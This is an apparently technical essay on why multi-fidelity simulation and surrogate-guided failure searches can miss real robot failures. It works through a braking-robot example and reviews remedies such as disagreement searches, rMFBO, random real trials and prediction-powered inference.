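Testers can find the failures a simulator misses only by running real trials of scenarios that passed in simulation, but those are the trials they have least reason to run. Several ordinary features of simulators, surrogates and search rules make those trials look even less necessary. The braking robot and its kinematic simulator illustrate most of these features. At top speed on the slipperiest floor, the real margin is 1.31 m below the simulated one, yet a tester could run dozens of real trials under other conditions without seeing a difference of more than 0.5 m.

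### A variable the cheap simulator lacks

The kinematic simulator gives the same margin on every floor because its formula has no friction term, so even a thousand runs contain no information about how the real margin depends on friction. In co-kriging, the gap between levels has to account for the whole effect of friction.

Some surrogates that take the level as an input make this worse by using the same length scales for every level. If the tester fits such a model to 1,000 simulator runs and ten real trials, the simulator runs dominate the fit and produce a very long length scale for friction. That is correct for the simulator, but it means the model's predictions of the real margin also hardly vary with friction.

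The tester may also leave the variable out of the scenario. If the settings include speed but not friction, the acquisition rule can't select a wet floor, and a real failure on one looks like random noise. In the lunar lander task of Shahrooei and colleagues, the search varied the starting position and velocity but not the wind, which differed only between levels, so it could not find the wind strength at which the controller starts to fail. The paper leaves levels with different input variables to future work.

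### Real trials that only check predicted failures

Suppose a software fault makes the braking robot react after 2 s instead of 0.2 s at speeds below 1 m/s. At 0.9 m/s on a dry floor, it would roll 1.8 m before braking and hit the obstacle, with a margin of −0.10 m, whereas both simulators give a margin of 1.70 m.

A search for the lowest margin would probably never test this scenario. If the surrogate has learned the usual delay from faster trials, it predicts a margin of 1.52 m at 0.9 m/s. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m and c = 2, the lower bound is 1.12 m. But on dry floors the real margin is below 1.12 m at every speed above about 1.67 m/s, so the search would keep choosing those speeds, because their lower bounds would stay below 1.12 m however many accurate trials it ran there.

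Published searches can miss failures in similar ways. Shahrooei and colleagues rechecked only failures, and the search by Osikowicz and colleagues doesn't rerun a scenario at a higher frame rate if it passes at a low one. The missed failure in the track tests of Fremont and colleagues illustrates why a large simulated margin isn't a safe reason to skip the check either.

### A gap that is small where the trials are

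Now suppose the tester records friction but runs every real trial on dry laboratory floors where μ is above 0.41. The kinematic simulator's only error on these floors is the missing reaction delay, so with a scale factor of 1 the gap is exactly −0.2·v. After trials at a few speeds, the surrogate predicts further dry-floor results almost perfectly.

The tester then uses it to predict the margin at 2.5 m/s on a wet floor with μ = 0.2:

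predicted margin = 1.02 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.52 m

true margin = 1.8 − 2.5²/(2 × 1.96) − 0.2 × 2.5 = −0.29 m

The 0.81 m error occurs because the simulator does not model the friction limit. Trials on a laboratory floor that is always kept clean and dry would never reveal this error.

The stated uncertainty can also be far too small. It depends on two settings of the gap's kernel: its prior standard deviation σ, and its length scale ℓ for friction. Suppose the real trials cover several speeds, including 2.5 m/s, on one floor with μ = 0.5. With a standard smooth kernel and noise-free results, the correlation between the gaps on the two floors is ρ = exp(−0.3²/(2ℓ²)), and

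standard deviation on the wet floor = σ·√(1 − ρ²)

The table shows the predictions for the wet floor at 2.5 m/s, assuming the gap has a prior mean of −0.3 m, its average over the range of speeds.

| Prior standard deviation of the gap | Length scale for friction | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Lower bound, m − 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 m | 3 | 0.52 m | 0.01 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.80 m | 3 | 0.52 m | 0.08 m | 0.36 m |
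| 0.12 m | 0.3 | 0.60 m | 0.10 m | 0.41 m |
| 0.80 m | 0.3 | 0.60 m | 0.64 m | −0.67 m |

With the settings in the first row, the true margin is 68 standard deviations below the prediction. The tester would have seen a warning only with the settings in the last row, which combine a wide prior with a short length scale. A wide prior alone has little effect because the model still treats the wet and dry floors as almost the same. More trials at other speeds on the dry floor wouldn't change any of these figures.

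Fitting the kernel to the data doesn't help. If all the trials are on one floor, they contain no information about the length scale for friction, so its value comes from the tester's prior or the software's defaults. Adding more dry floors makes the model more confident about the wet one, because the gap between levels is the same on every dry floor and the likelihood therefore increases with the length scale.

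The size of the gap is also hard to estimate. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) reports that quite different combinations of size and correlation range can fit a limited set of results about equally well. On dry floors, the gap varies by only 0.4 m between the slowest and fastest runs, so the data don't rule out a small σ.

A wider prior on the gap would therefore have prevented the error only if the tester had also chosen a short length scale for friction and kept the dry-floor results from overriding it. The tester would have had to justify these choices from engineering knowledge, such as the fact that tyres grip less on wet floors. A tester who thought of that could also have added friction to the simulator.

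### Omissions that every simulator shares

A more detailed simulator can reveal a cheaper one's errors only if it doesn't share them. The physics simulator would correct the kinematic simulator's predictions on wet floors, but it wouldn't reveal the effect of the reaction delay, because both simulators omit it.

Tuning a cheap simulator to match a detailed one has the same limit. Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, propose searching for failures while adjusting the cheap simulator's fidelity settings to minimize the total difference between the two simulators' trajectories over a sample of tasks. Even if this worked perfectly for the braking robot, the cheap simulator would reproduce the physics simulator's margin of 0.21 m in the scenario where the real robot fails by 0.29 m.

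Summing the differences over sampled tasks can also hide a large difference in a small region. The margins in the kinematic and physics simulators differ by 4.5 cm on average over the whole range, but by 81 cm in the dangerous corner. Squaring the differences, as Baheri and Kochenderfer suggest, gives that corner more weight if the sample includes it.

Their theory also assumes that changing the fidelity settings by some amount changes the margin by at most a constant C times that amount. They say this follows from an earlier theorem, but that theorem only limits how much the margin changes between scenarios at fixed settings. C must also be large enough for the worst scenario. Turning off the friction limit has no effect on dry floors, so a tester who estimated C from dry-floor runs would get zero.

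### Training and testing in the same simulator

Shahrooei and colleagues tested their controllers in the simulator they had used for training, and Osikowicz and colleagues tested a driver that MetaDrive's contributors had trained. Training in a simulator tends to remove the failures that the simulator can reproduce and leave the rest.

Suppose an engineer trains a new controller in the physics simulator to brake as late as possible while stopping 5 cm short of the obstacle. The real robot still reacts 0.2 s late, so its margin is 0.05 − 0.2·v, which is negative at every speed above 0.25 m/s. The robot now fails over the whole range instead of about 0.4% of it, but the simulator shows no failures before or after training.

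The simulated margin is also now 5 cm everywhere, so it can't be used to choose where to run a real trial. Even if the engineer had asked for 20 cm, which a careful tester might trust more, the robot would still fail at every speed above 1 m/s.

Neither study measured how much harm this arrangement does in practice.

### A frame-rate test with a reassuring result

Osikowicz and colleagues also used their 1,000 MetaDrive scenarios, each run at four frame rates, to measure how much fidelity affects the driving score. The score, which ranges from 0 to 1, changed by less than 0.05 from each frame rate to the next in 92.5% of scenarios. The researchers inspected the rest and saw no structural feature, such as a particular road shape, that set them apart.

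The score is the share of the route completed times the share of time spent in the correct lane, multiplied by 0.65 for each collision with a sidewalk and 0.60 for each collision with a vehicle. One vehicle collision lowers a perfect score from 1 to 0.6, so a change below 0.05 usually means the number of collisions stayed the same. Missed failures, where the car crashes only at the higher frame rate, are most likely among the 7.5% of cases where the score changed by 0.05 or more.

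The braking robot's two simulators would look just as good on a test like this. Their margins are within 20 cm of each other over about 92% of the range, but the real robot fails only in the remaining 8%.

Comparing adjacent frame rates can also understate the difference between 10 and 60 frames per second, which matters most here because the search uses runs at 10 to predict results at 60. Three changes of 0.04 in the same direction would each count as small but add up to 0.12. The paper doesn't report the difference between 10 and 60 directly. It is also unclear whether 92.5% is the share of scenarios in which all three changes were small or the share of individual comparisons with a small change. If it is the share of comparisons, 225 of the 3,000 had large changes, and these could affect up to 22.5% of the scenarios.

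Some of the changes may be random. When Osikowicz and colleagues ran 9,729 scenarios twice at the highest frame rate, 1.52% gave a different result the second time.

They see the lack of a visible pattern as a reason to use a surrogate, which might learn a relationship too complex to notice by eye. This is possible, but a surrogate predicts new results from similar scenarios, so it needs a pattern to learn. With 461 inputs and perhaps 75 sensitive scenarios, it would have few examples. If there is no pattern, a surrogate can't identify which low-fidelity passes need a second run.

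### When a parameter absorbs the gap

Engineers often calibrate a simulator by adjusting its parameters until it matches real trials. This can hide a gap between the simulator and reality, because a wrong parameter value and a missing piece of physics can have the same effect on the results. In *Learning About Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) conclude that only meaningful prior information can separate the two.

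For any parameter value, adding the gap between reality and the simulator's output makes the corrected simulator match reality exactly. More trials in the same range therefore determine the sum of the output and the gap more precisely, but not how to divide that sum between them.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) illustrates this with a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is βx, with a true β of 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fitting the simulator to 91 observations between x = 0.1 and x = 4, without a term for the gap between simulator and reality, gave a β of 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The estimate is more than six standard deviations too low, and more data would only shrink the standard deviation. At x = 6, the fitted simulator predicts an output of 3.43, while the real output is 3.00.

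Adding a Gaussian process for the gap made predictions accurate within the range of the data, but the estimate of β still missed the true value. More data didn't improve the prediction at x = 6. O'Hagan explains that the model has no information about the gap far from the data, so it returns the calibrated simulator's prediction. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only with a realistic prior. In O'Hagan's example, the gap was zero with zero slope at x = 0 and became increasingly negative as x increased.

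The same problem can hide the braking robot's failure. Suppose the tester uses the physics simulator but isn't sure of the robot's maximum braking rate, and again has only dry-floor trials. Two explanations fit those trials perfectly:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum braking rate | 4 m/s² | 2.44 m/s² |
| Gap on dry floors | −0.2·v | 0.08·v² − 0.2·v |
| Largest size of the gap | 0.50 m | 0.125 m |
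| Predicted margin at 2.5 m/s on the wet floor | −0.29 m | 0.21 m |

The first explanation is correct. The second replaces the reaction delay with weaker braking, which has the same effect at 2.5 m/s on dry floors. On the wet floor, friction limits braking to 1.96 m/s² whichever maximum the tester assumes, so assuming a lower maximum changes nothing. The prediction then leaves out the delay, and the robot appears to pass. Measuring the robot's braking rate directly on a dry floor would show which explanation is right.

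A prior that favours small gaps would favour the wrong explanation here. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) gives such priors as one way to separate parameters from the gap, and *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) limits the gap's size for the same purpose. Favouring small gaps conflicts with using a wide prior to avoid overconfidence on untested floors. According to the review, the prior on the gap can also still influence the parameter estimates however much data the tester collects.

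Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, use a different constraint. They fix the average gap over chosen regions at a value based on prior knowledge, or at zero if the tester has none. On dry floors, the braking robot's true average gap is −0.3 m over the range of speeds. Using that value would give the correct braking rate of 4 m/s², but using zero would give 2.07 m/s² and a predicted wet-floor margin of 0.43 m, which is even further from the truth. Li and Xiong report accurate predictions well beyond their data for mirrors used in chip manufacturing, so the approach can work, but its accuracy depends on how close the assumed average is to the real one.

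### Whether honest uncertainty would find the wet floor

A defender of multi-fidelity search could reply that these are examples of badly fitted models. A correct model would assign high uncertainty to floors on which the robot has never run. The acquisition rule favours uncertain scenarios, so it would choose a trial on the wet floor, which would reveal the failure.

The dry-floor example largely supports this argument. With the wide prior and short length scale in the last row of the earlier table, the lowest bound is −0.67 m. Two top-speed scenarios share this bound, on the floors with μ = 0.2 and μ = 0.8, which are equally far from the tested floor. The search would therefore reach the wet floor within two trials.

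Even the overconfident settings in the first row could lead a tester to the failure. The wet floor's lower bound of 0.50 m is only slightly below the 0.52 m measured on the dry floor, but it ties for the lowest in the range. A tester who kept running the scenario with the lowest bound would soon try the wet floor, unless they stopped once every bound was positive.

A rule that selects trials by expected information would also be unlikely to choose the wet floor with those settings. If repeated real runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a trial there would be expected to provide only about 0.007 nats of information about its margin, compared with 1.86 nats for the settings in the last row. The rule would therefore be most likely to skip the trial when the model's confidence is least justified.

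With more settings, the lowest-bound rule also becomes less reliable. It tends to explore settings with short length scales first, because uncertainty grows fastest along them. Friction has a long length scale in the dry-floor data, so the rule tends to explore it late. The failure needs both high speed and low friction. Ten settings form 45 pairs, each with four combinations of high and low values. That makes 180 combinations, far more than the usual number of real trials. If the model is correctly uncertain about all ten settings, the tester still can't use it to choose which pair to try first.

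A correct model is also hard to specify in advance. An ordinary kernel assumes the gap varies equally on every floor, so if testers make the kernel settings cautious enough for wet floors, they will also run a trial on the floor with μ = 0.8, where they learn nothing new about friction. If they never listed friction as a test variable, the model has no uncertainty about friction to explore, however wide the prior on the gap.

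## Ways to find a gap the model does not expect

A search for the lowest margin runs real trials where the surrogate predicts a low margin. To find failures that the surrogate doesn't predict, a tester needs to choose some trials another way, such as by searching for differences between the fidelity levels or by picking trials at random.

### Searching for the largest difference

An optimizer that designs a robot controller in simulation can produce one that works badly on the real machine. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) account for the simulator's limits with a *transferability function*, which maps a description of a candidate controller to a score for how well the simulation matches reality. The optimizer can then favour controllers that perform well in simulation and that the simulator models accurately.

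A failure search can use the same idea in reverse, by looking for scenarios that the simulator gets wrong:

1. Run a few scenarios on both the simulator and the robot, and record the size of the difference between the two margins.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these differences.
3. Choose the scenario where the predicted difference plus c standard deviations is largest, and run it at both levels.
4. Refit the model and repeat.

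The model in step 2 is the gap model from co-kriging with a scale factor of 1, except that it ignores the sign. Only the acquisition rule is new, but it can lead to very different trials. For example, the software fault from the previous section delays braking at speeds below 1 m/s and causes a failure at 0.9 m/s on a dry floor. A search for the lowest margin never reached that failure.

With the same surrogate, the predicted difference at 0.9 m/s is 0.18 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, so the prediction plus c = 2 standard deviations is 0.58 m. Accurate trials at top speed on dry floors have already shown a difference of 0.50 m. The slow scenario therefore ranks higher, and the search will run it after any scenarios that rank above it. The real margin in the slow scenario is 1.80 m below the simulated one.

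This still depends on the surrogate's uncertainty. If the standard deviation at 0.9 m/s were below 0.16 m, the top-speed scenarios would rank higher and the search could stay at top speed. The search can also waste trials on harmless differences, such as a robot stopping a metre shorter than predicted, or a metre later when it had 5 m to spare. Keeping the sign of the difference avoids the first kind of waste. Skipping scenarios with very large simulated margins reduces the second, but could miss a very large error.

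Comparing the full records of a run reveals more than comparing the margins. At 1 m/s on a dry floor, the ordinary braking robot stops with 1.48 m to spare, compared with 1.68 m in simulation. A tester could easily dismiss the 20 cm difference, but would also see in the log that the robot started to brake 0.2 s later than the simulated one. With that delay added, the physics simulator would correctly predict the margin of −0.29 m at top speed on the slipperiest floor. One slow, safe trial would have been enough because the delay is the same at every speed, although its effect on the margin varies.

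### Improving the simulator during the search

Baheri and Kochenderfer's method tunes a low-fidelity simulator to match a detailed one during the search. An inner loop looks for the scenario with the lowest margin in the low-fidelity simulator, and an outer loop adjusts that simulator's settings. The researchers expect the failures to show where accuracy matters and the new settings to make the next search more reliable.

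However, their formula for the outer loop leaves out this link, because the sum of differences it minimizes doesn't include the scenarios found by the inner loop. A tester could add them by running the detailed simulator once for each new scenario. The other detailed runs don't depend on the cheap simulator's settings, so the tester can store and reuse them.

Even with this repair, the method can miss a difference when the cheap simulator lacks a variable. Suppose the friction limit is a setting that the outer loop can turn on, and it starts off. The lowest simulated margin is then 1.02 m at top speed on every floor, so the inner loop's choice of floor is arbitrary. If the chosen floor fell within about 65% of the friction range, the detailed simulator would also give 1.02 m, and nothing would prompt the outer loop to turn the friction limit on. If the tester chose among the tied floors at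 random and repeated the search five times, the chance of picking a floor slippery enough to reveal the difference at least once would be about 88%.

The paper has no experiments, and its theorems give limited reassurance. The convergence proof assumes that each loop reaches a stationary point, then concludes that the whole method reaches an optimal solution. But a stationary point can be a local minimum, such as a scenario the robot narrowly passes when it would fail a distant one.

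The total number of samples is n·K₁·K₂, where n is the number of samples per iteration and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of iterations in the two loops. The paper suggests setting n to at least (2L²/ε²)·ln(2/δ), where L limits how fast the objective can change, ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed chance of exceeding it. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is at least 738. If each loop took 20 iterations, the total would be about 295,000 samples, which is practical only for fast simulators. A physical robot could replace the detailed simulator in such a design only for a small number of stored runs.

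### Comparing independent simulators

Two simulators built by different teams with different physics are less likely to share an error than two versions of the same one. *Two is Better Than One* tests this idea with neural networks that keep a car in its lane. The two lower-fidelity simulators are BeamNG, which models the car as masses joined by springs, and Udacity's simulator, which treats it as a rigid body. The highest-fidelity level is a digital twin of a 1:16 scale electric car.

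For each simulator, an evolutionary search generated roads that were hard for the network. The researchers then ran each simulator's roads in the other one, so both had results for the same roads. They grouped the roads into cells by the number of turns and the sharpness of the curves, calculated the share of failures in each cell, and multiplied the two simulators' shares. A cell got a high score only if the network often failed there in both simulators.

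The study covered three networks, each trained once on plain simulator images and once on images altered to look real. In four of these six cases, the combined score predicted the twin's failures better than either simulator alone. The table averages the results over all six cases. Its last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a score picks out the cells with failures. The area is 1 for a perfect score and would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for a random one here.

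| Predictor of failures on the twin | Average correlation | Average area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG alone | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Udacity alone | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Both combined | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On average, the combination was only slightly better than BeamNG. Its main benefit was protection against relying on the worse simulator, because a tester without a digital twin wouldn't know which one that was. The networks had also trained on images from all three simulators, including the twin, so the results may be more consistent than for a controller that had never seen its target environment.

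Multiplying the two simulators' failure shares is a questionable way to combine them. If 3 of the 10 roads in a cell fail in each simulator, the product is 9%, but the share that fails in both could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, depending on how many of the failing roads are the same. Since both simulators ran every road, the researchers could have counted the shared failures directly.

Reporting only the failures that both simulators agree on reduces false alarms, but it also discards any failure that only one simulator can reproduce, which is a problem when looking for unexpected gaps. Discarding such failures was right in one cell, where the roads failed only in Udacity's simulator and passed on the twin. In another case, the simulator that reproduces the failure could be the only one that models the relevant physics.

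A tester looking for gaps should therefore do the opposite and run real trials where the simulators disagree. There may be too many of these scenarios to run them all. In Borg and colleagues' pedestrian-detection tests, the two simulators gave different verdicts on 213 of the 800 scenarios. Fremont and colleagues made about 25 runs a day in their track tests, and at that pace all 213 would take more than eight days. The tester could rank them by how badly the worse of the two simulations failed and run the most alarming first.

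Comparing pass/fail verdicts would also miss the braking robot's problem, because the robot passes every scenario in both simulators. Comparing margins works much better, because the simulators' margins differ most in the scenario where the real robot's margin is lowest.

Disagreement between simulators helps a tester choose what to try on the robot only if it is limited to some of the scenarios. The GR00T N1.6 controller that Kim tested passed almost every run in one simulator and none in the other, so the tester can't use the difference to pick a scenario. The choice of simulator may not be the main cause of the difference. Kim cites LIBERO-PRO, a study in which controllers that had scored over 90% fell to nearly zero when the object positions, instructions or surroundings changed within a single simulator.

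### Limiting the harm of an unreliable source

A search that uses a bad simulator can do worse than one that leaves it out. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this on a standard test function with six inputs. Each run of a cheap source used a fifth as much of the budget as a run of the function itself. When the cheap source was a biased version of the function, an entropy-based multi-fidelity method got close to the optimum faster than the single-level version. When the cheap source was an unrelated function, the multi-fidelity method's average result over 100 repetitions never caught up with the single-level version's. The method kept making a high proportion of cheap runs, and Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it wasted too much of the budget learning that the two functions were unrelated.

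Their remedy, rMFBO, keeps a more cautious search running alongside the multi-fidelity one. In each round:

1. A surrogate of the top level alone proposes a scenario for a top-level run.
2. A multi-fidelity surrogate proposes its own scenario and level.
3. The tester accepts the multi-fidelity proposal only if it offers enough information per unit of cost and if the multi-fidelity surrogate can already predict the top-level result of the cautious proposal with a standard deviation of at most c₁.
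4. After accepting it, the tester gives the multi-fidelity surrogate's prediction for the cautious proposal to the top-level surrogate, as if it were a real result. Otherwise, the tester runs the cautious proposal at the top level.

The simulator can therefore replace a real trial only when the combined model assigns a low uncertainty to the result of that trial. In the earlier co-kriging example, simulations alone could not reduce the standard deviation of the real margin below 0.44 m. With c₁ = 0.3 m, the tester would have to run the robot until a real trial at a nearby scenario reduced it to 0.26 m. With c₁ close to zero, the method becomes an ordinary single-level search.

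In the test with the unrelated function, rMFBO's results stayed close to those of the single-level search, and with the biased version it still benefited from the low-fidelity runs. Mikkola and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, its result can be only a limited amount worse than that of the single-level search. rMFBO uses its top-level runs on scenarios where the combined model is uncertain, whereas the forced top-level runs of Osikowicz and colleagues happen at random.

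The guarantee assumes that the surrogate's kernel is known, so it doesn't cover a surrogate that makes wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In the previous section's dry-floor example, the settings that gave the lowest uncertainty predicted a margin of 0.52 m at top speed on the wet floor, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the cautious search proposed that scenario, the uncertainty would be far below any reasonable c₁. As long as the multi-fidelity proposal offered enough information, the tester would skip the trial and record 0.52 m as the result, even though the real robot would have hit the obstacle.

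The last step of rMFBO probably wouldn't catch the error either. It considers every scenario whose prediction has a standard deviation of at most c₁ and runs the one with the best prediction at the top level. In a failure search, that is the scenario with the lowest predicted margin. The predicted margin at top speed is about a millimetre lower on the dry floor, which the tester has already tried, than on the wet one, so the final check would repeat a trial that passes.

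The method is also guaranteed only to do about as well as the single-level search, which may find nothing in 15 trials. It may help more with finding unexpected gaps by making unusual sources safer to include. Mikkola and colleagues suggest using it with human experts, whose knowledge of the problem varies. An engineer who suspects that wet floors cause failures could then be another low-fidelity source, and a wrong hunch would do limited damage.

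### Random real trials

Unlike the methods above, random real trials don't need a model or a simulator to decide where to look. The tester draws scenarios at random from the conditions the robot will meet, runs them on the robot, and counts the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence if all n trials pass. The table also gives the time the trials would take at 14.8 runs an hour, the manual rate that Sandhu and colleagues measured.

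| Random trials, all passing | Highest plausible failure rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 hours |
| 750 | 0.4% | 51 hours |

The bound holds however wrong the simulator is, but only if the robot doesn't change during the trials and the scenarios are drawn at random from a distribution that reflects actual use. Runs that a search selected therefore don't count towards n. The choice of distribution can change the failure rate considerably. The braking robot fails in about 0.4% of scenarios if speeds and floors are uniformly distributed, but it would fail on 7.5% of the same floors if it always drove at top speed.

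Thirty random trials would probably miss the braking robot's failures, but they are much more likely to reveal that something is wrong with the simulator. Suppose the tester also runs each of the 30 scenarios in the kinematic simulator. On dry floors, the real margin is never more than 0.5 m below the simulated one. A shortfall of more than 0.6 m occurs over about 7% of the range, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the 30 trials will show one. Most trials with such a shortfall still pass, so a tester who recorded only passes and failures would usually miss the discrepancy.

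The same trials can test the surrogate's stated uncertainty. Before each one, the tester writes down the surrogate's 95% interval for the margin. If the intervals are right, about 1.5 of the 30 results should fall outside them. If the errors are also independent, five or more would fall outside only 1.6% of the time, so a count that high would be good evidence that the surrogate is overconfident. Trials that the search selects are less suitable for this test because they cluster in regions chosen using the surrogate's predictions.

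A tester can concentrate random trials where the simulators disagree. The braking robot's two simulators disagree most in the corner with speeds above 2 m/s and friction below 0.3. This corner covers about 4% of the range, and the real robot fails in about 9% of it. Thirty random trials in the corner have a 94% chance of finding a failure, compared with 11% for thirty trials across the whole range. If the tester drew only from scenarios where the simulated margins differ by more than 0.5 m, the robot would fail in about a third of the trials.

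The improvement comes from luck as much as from method. The simulators disagree about friction, which happens to be one of the two factors behind the failure. Both omit the reaction delay, so comparing them can't reveal a failure caused by delay alone, such as the one from the low-speed software fault. That fault makes the robot fail over about 7.6% of the range, all of it below 1 m/s, and a tester who stayed in the slippery corner would never see it.

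| How the tester draws 30 trials | Chance of finding the slippery-floor failure | Chance of finding the slow-speed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 11% | 90% |
| Slippery corner only | 94% | 0% |
| 15 from each | 77% | 69% |

Splitting the trials is reasonable if you don't know which of the two problems the robot has. If 30 trials in the corner all pass, the upper bound on failures there becomes 9.5% of the corner, or 0.4% of the whole range, but the trials give no information about the other 96% of the range.

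### Correcting a simulated failure rate

The bounds above ignore the simulator completely. If a tester wants to estimate how often the robot fails, simulations can make the estimate more precise without the tester having to trust them. Statisticians have long used *control variates* for this purpose, and a newer version is called *prediction-powered inference*. Both combine a small number of scenarios run at both levels with many further simulations:

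estimate = R + λ·(S − P)

R is the share of the paired scenarios that fail on the robot, P is the share of those same scenarios that fail in simulation, and S is the share of the further simulations that fail. The coefficient λ is the weight given to the simulations. Basic prediction-powered inference uses λ = 1, while control variates use the value that makes the estimate most precise.

For example, suppose the tester runs 50 random scenarios both on the robot and in simulation. Eight fail on the robot (16%) and five fail in simulation (10%). In 5,000 further simulations, 12% fail, which suggests that the 50 scenarios were slightly easier than average. With λ = 1, the estimated failure rate on the robot is 16% + 2% = 18%, and with λ = 0.5 it is 17%.

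A poor simulator doesn't bias the result. Both sets of scenarios come from the same distribution, so P and S have the same expected value, and the correction averages zero for any fixed λ. If the simulator's failures have nothing to do with the robot's, the correction still averages zero, but it adds noise that widens the confidence interval. Choosing λ from the same 50 trials introduces a small bias, which the tester can avoid by choosing λ from earlier data.

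How much the simulations help depends on the correlation ρ between the simulated and real results. With n paired scenarios, N further simulations and the best λ, the variance is

variance = (variance from n real trials alone) × (1 − ρ²·N/(N + n))

The table shows the number of real trials equivalent to 50 paired trials plus 5,000 further simulations, calculated with this formula. The last column is for λ = 1, assuming that failures are equally common at both levels.

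| Correlation between failures | Equivalent real trials, best λ | Equivalent real trials, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 250 | 238 |
| 0.6 | 78 | 62 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 35 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

With the best λ, a useless simulator does not change the estimate's precision. With λ = 1, the estimate is less precise than one from the 50 real trials alone if the correlation is below about 0.5. Running more simulations barely changes these figures, because the number of paired trials is what limits precision. Even unlimited simulations would raise the 78 in the second row only slightly.

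The formula uses the correlation between failures, which can be much lower than the correlation between margins. In an earlier example, the margins at the two levels had a correlation of 0.9, the robot failed in 2.3% of scenarios at each level, and 59% of the simulated failures transferred. When failures are equally common at both levels, the correlation between them is (t − p)/(1 − p), where t is the transfer rate and p is the failure rate. This gives 0.58, so 50 paired trials would be worth about 75 real ones. For the example's rarer failures, which occurred in 0.13% of scenarios, the 50 paired trials would be worth just over 60.

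Results from robot arms are in a similar range. In Hickok's 225 paired runs, the correlation between simulated and real failures was about 0.46. At that correlation, 50 paired trials would be as informative as about 64 real trials alone, saving roughly 21% of the real trials. The runs pool five controllers of different ability, so the correlation for any one of them could be lower.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies prediction-powered inference to robot arms in a system called SureSim. SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for small samples, whereas the usual ones are accurate only with many trials. The tests varied objects and starting conditions together and used two learned controllers: a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise, and a version of the general-purpose controller π₀ tuned on several tasks.

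SureSim reached similar bounds on average performance with over 20–25% less hardware testing. If its intervals followed the variance formula above, that saving would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.5. The saving is useful but modest compared with those reported for failure searches in simulators, and it applies to estimating average performance, not to locating particular failures.

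### Rare failures and missed failures

Correcting a simulated rate works best when failures are common. The braking robot never fails in either simulator, so P and S are both zero and the correction is always zero. The 50 paired trials therefore provide exactly as much information as 50 real trials alone.

The tester can replace the simulated failures with any other prediction computed from the simulation. For example, flagging every scenario in which the physics simulator's margin is below 0.5 m would, as before, catch all of the real failures with few false alarms, so the correlation with real failures is about 0.92. By the variance formula, 50 paired trials would then be as precise as about 310 unpaired ones. But the tester would need to know the right threshold in advance, because there is about an 83% chance that all 50 real trials would pass, leaving no failures from which to learn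 it.

Simulations can improve an estimated average more easily than a guaranteed bound. Suppose the tester has chosen the 0.5 m threshold and the 50 paired trials include no failure outside the flagged scenarios. By the same calculation as for random trials, such missed failures could still occur in up to 5.8% of scenarios at 95% confidence, which is also the bound from 50 passing trials without a simulator. The simulations can show precisely that only 0.45% of scenarios are flagged, but they can't lower the 5.8% bound, because it covers failures that the simulator doesn't flag.
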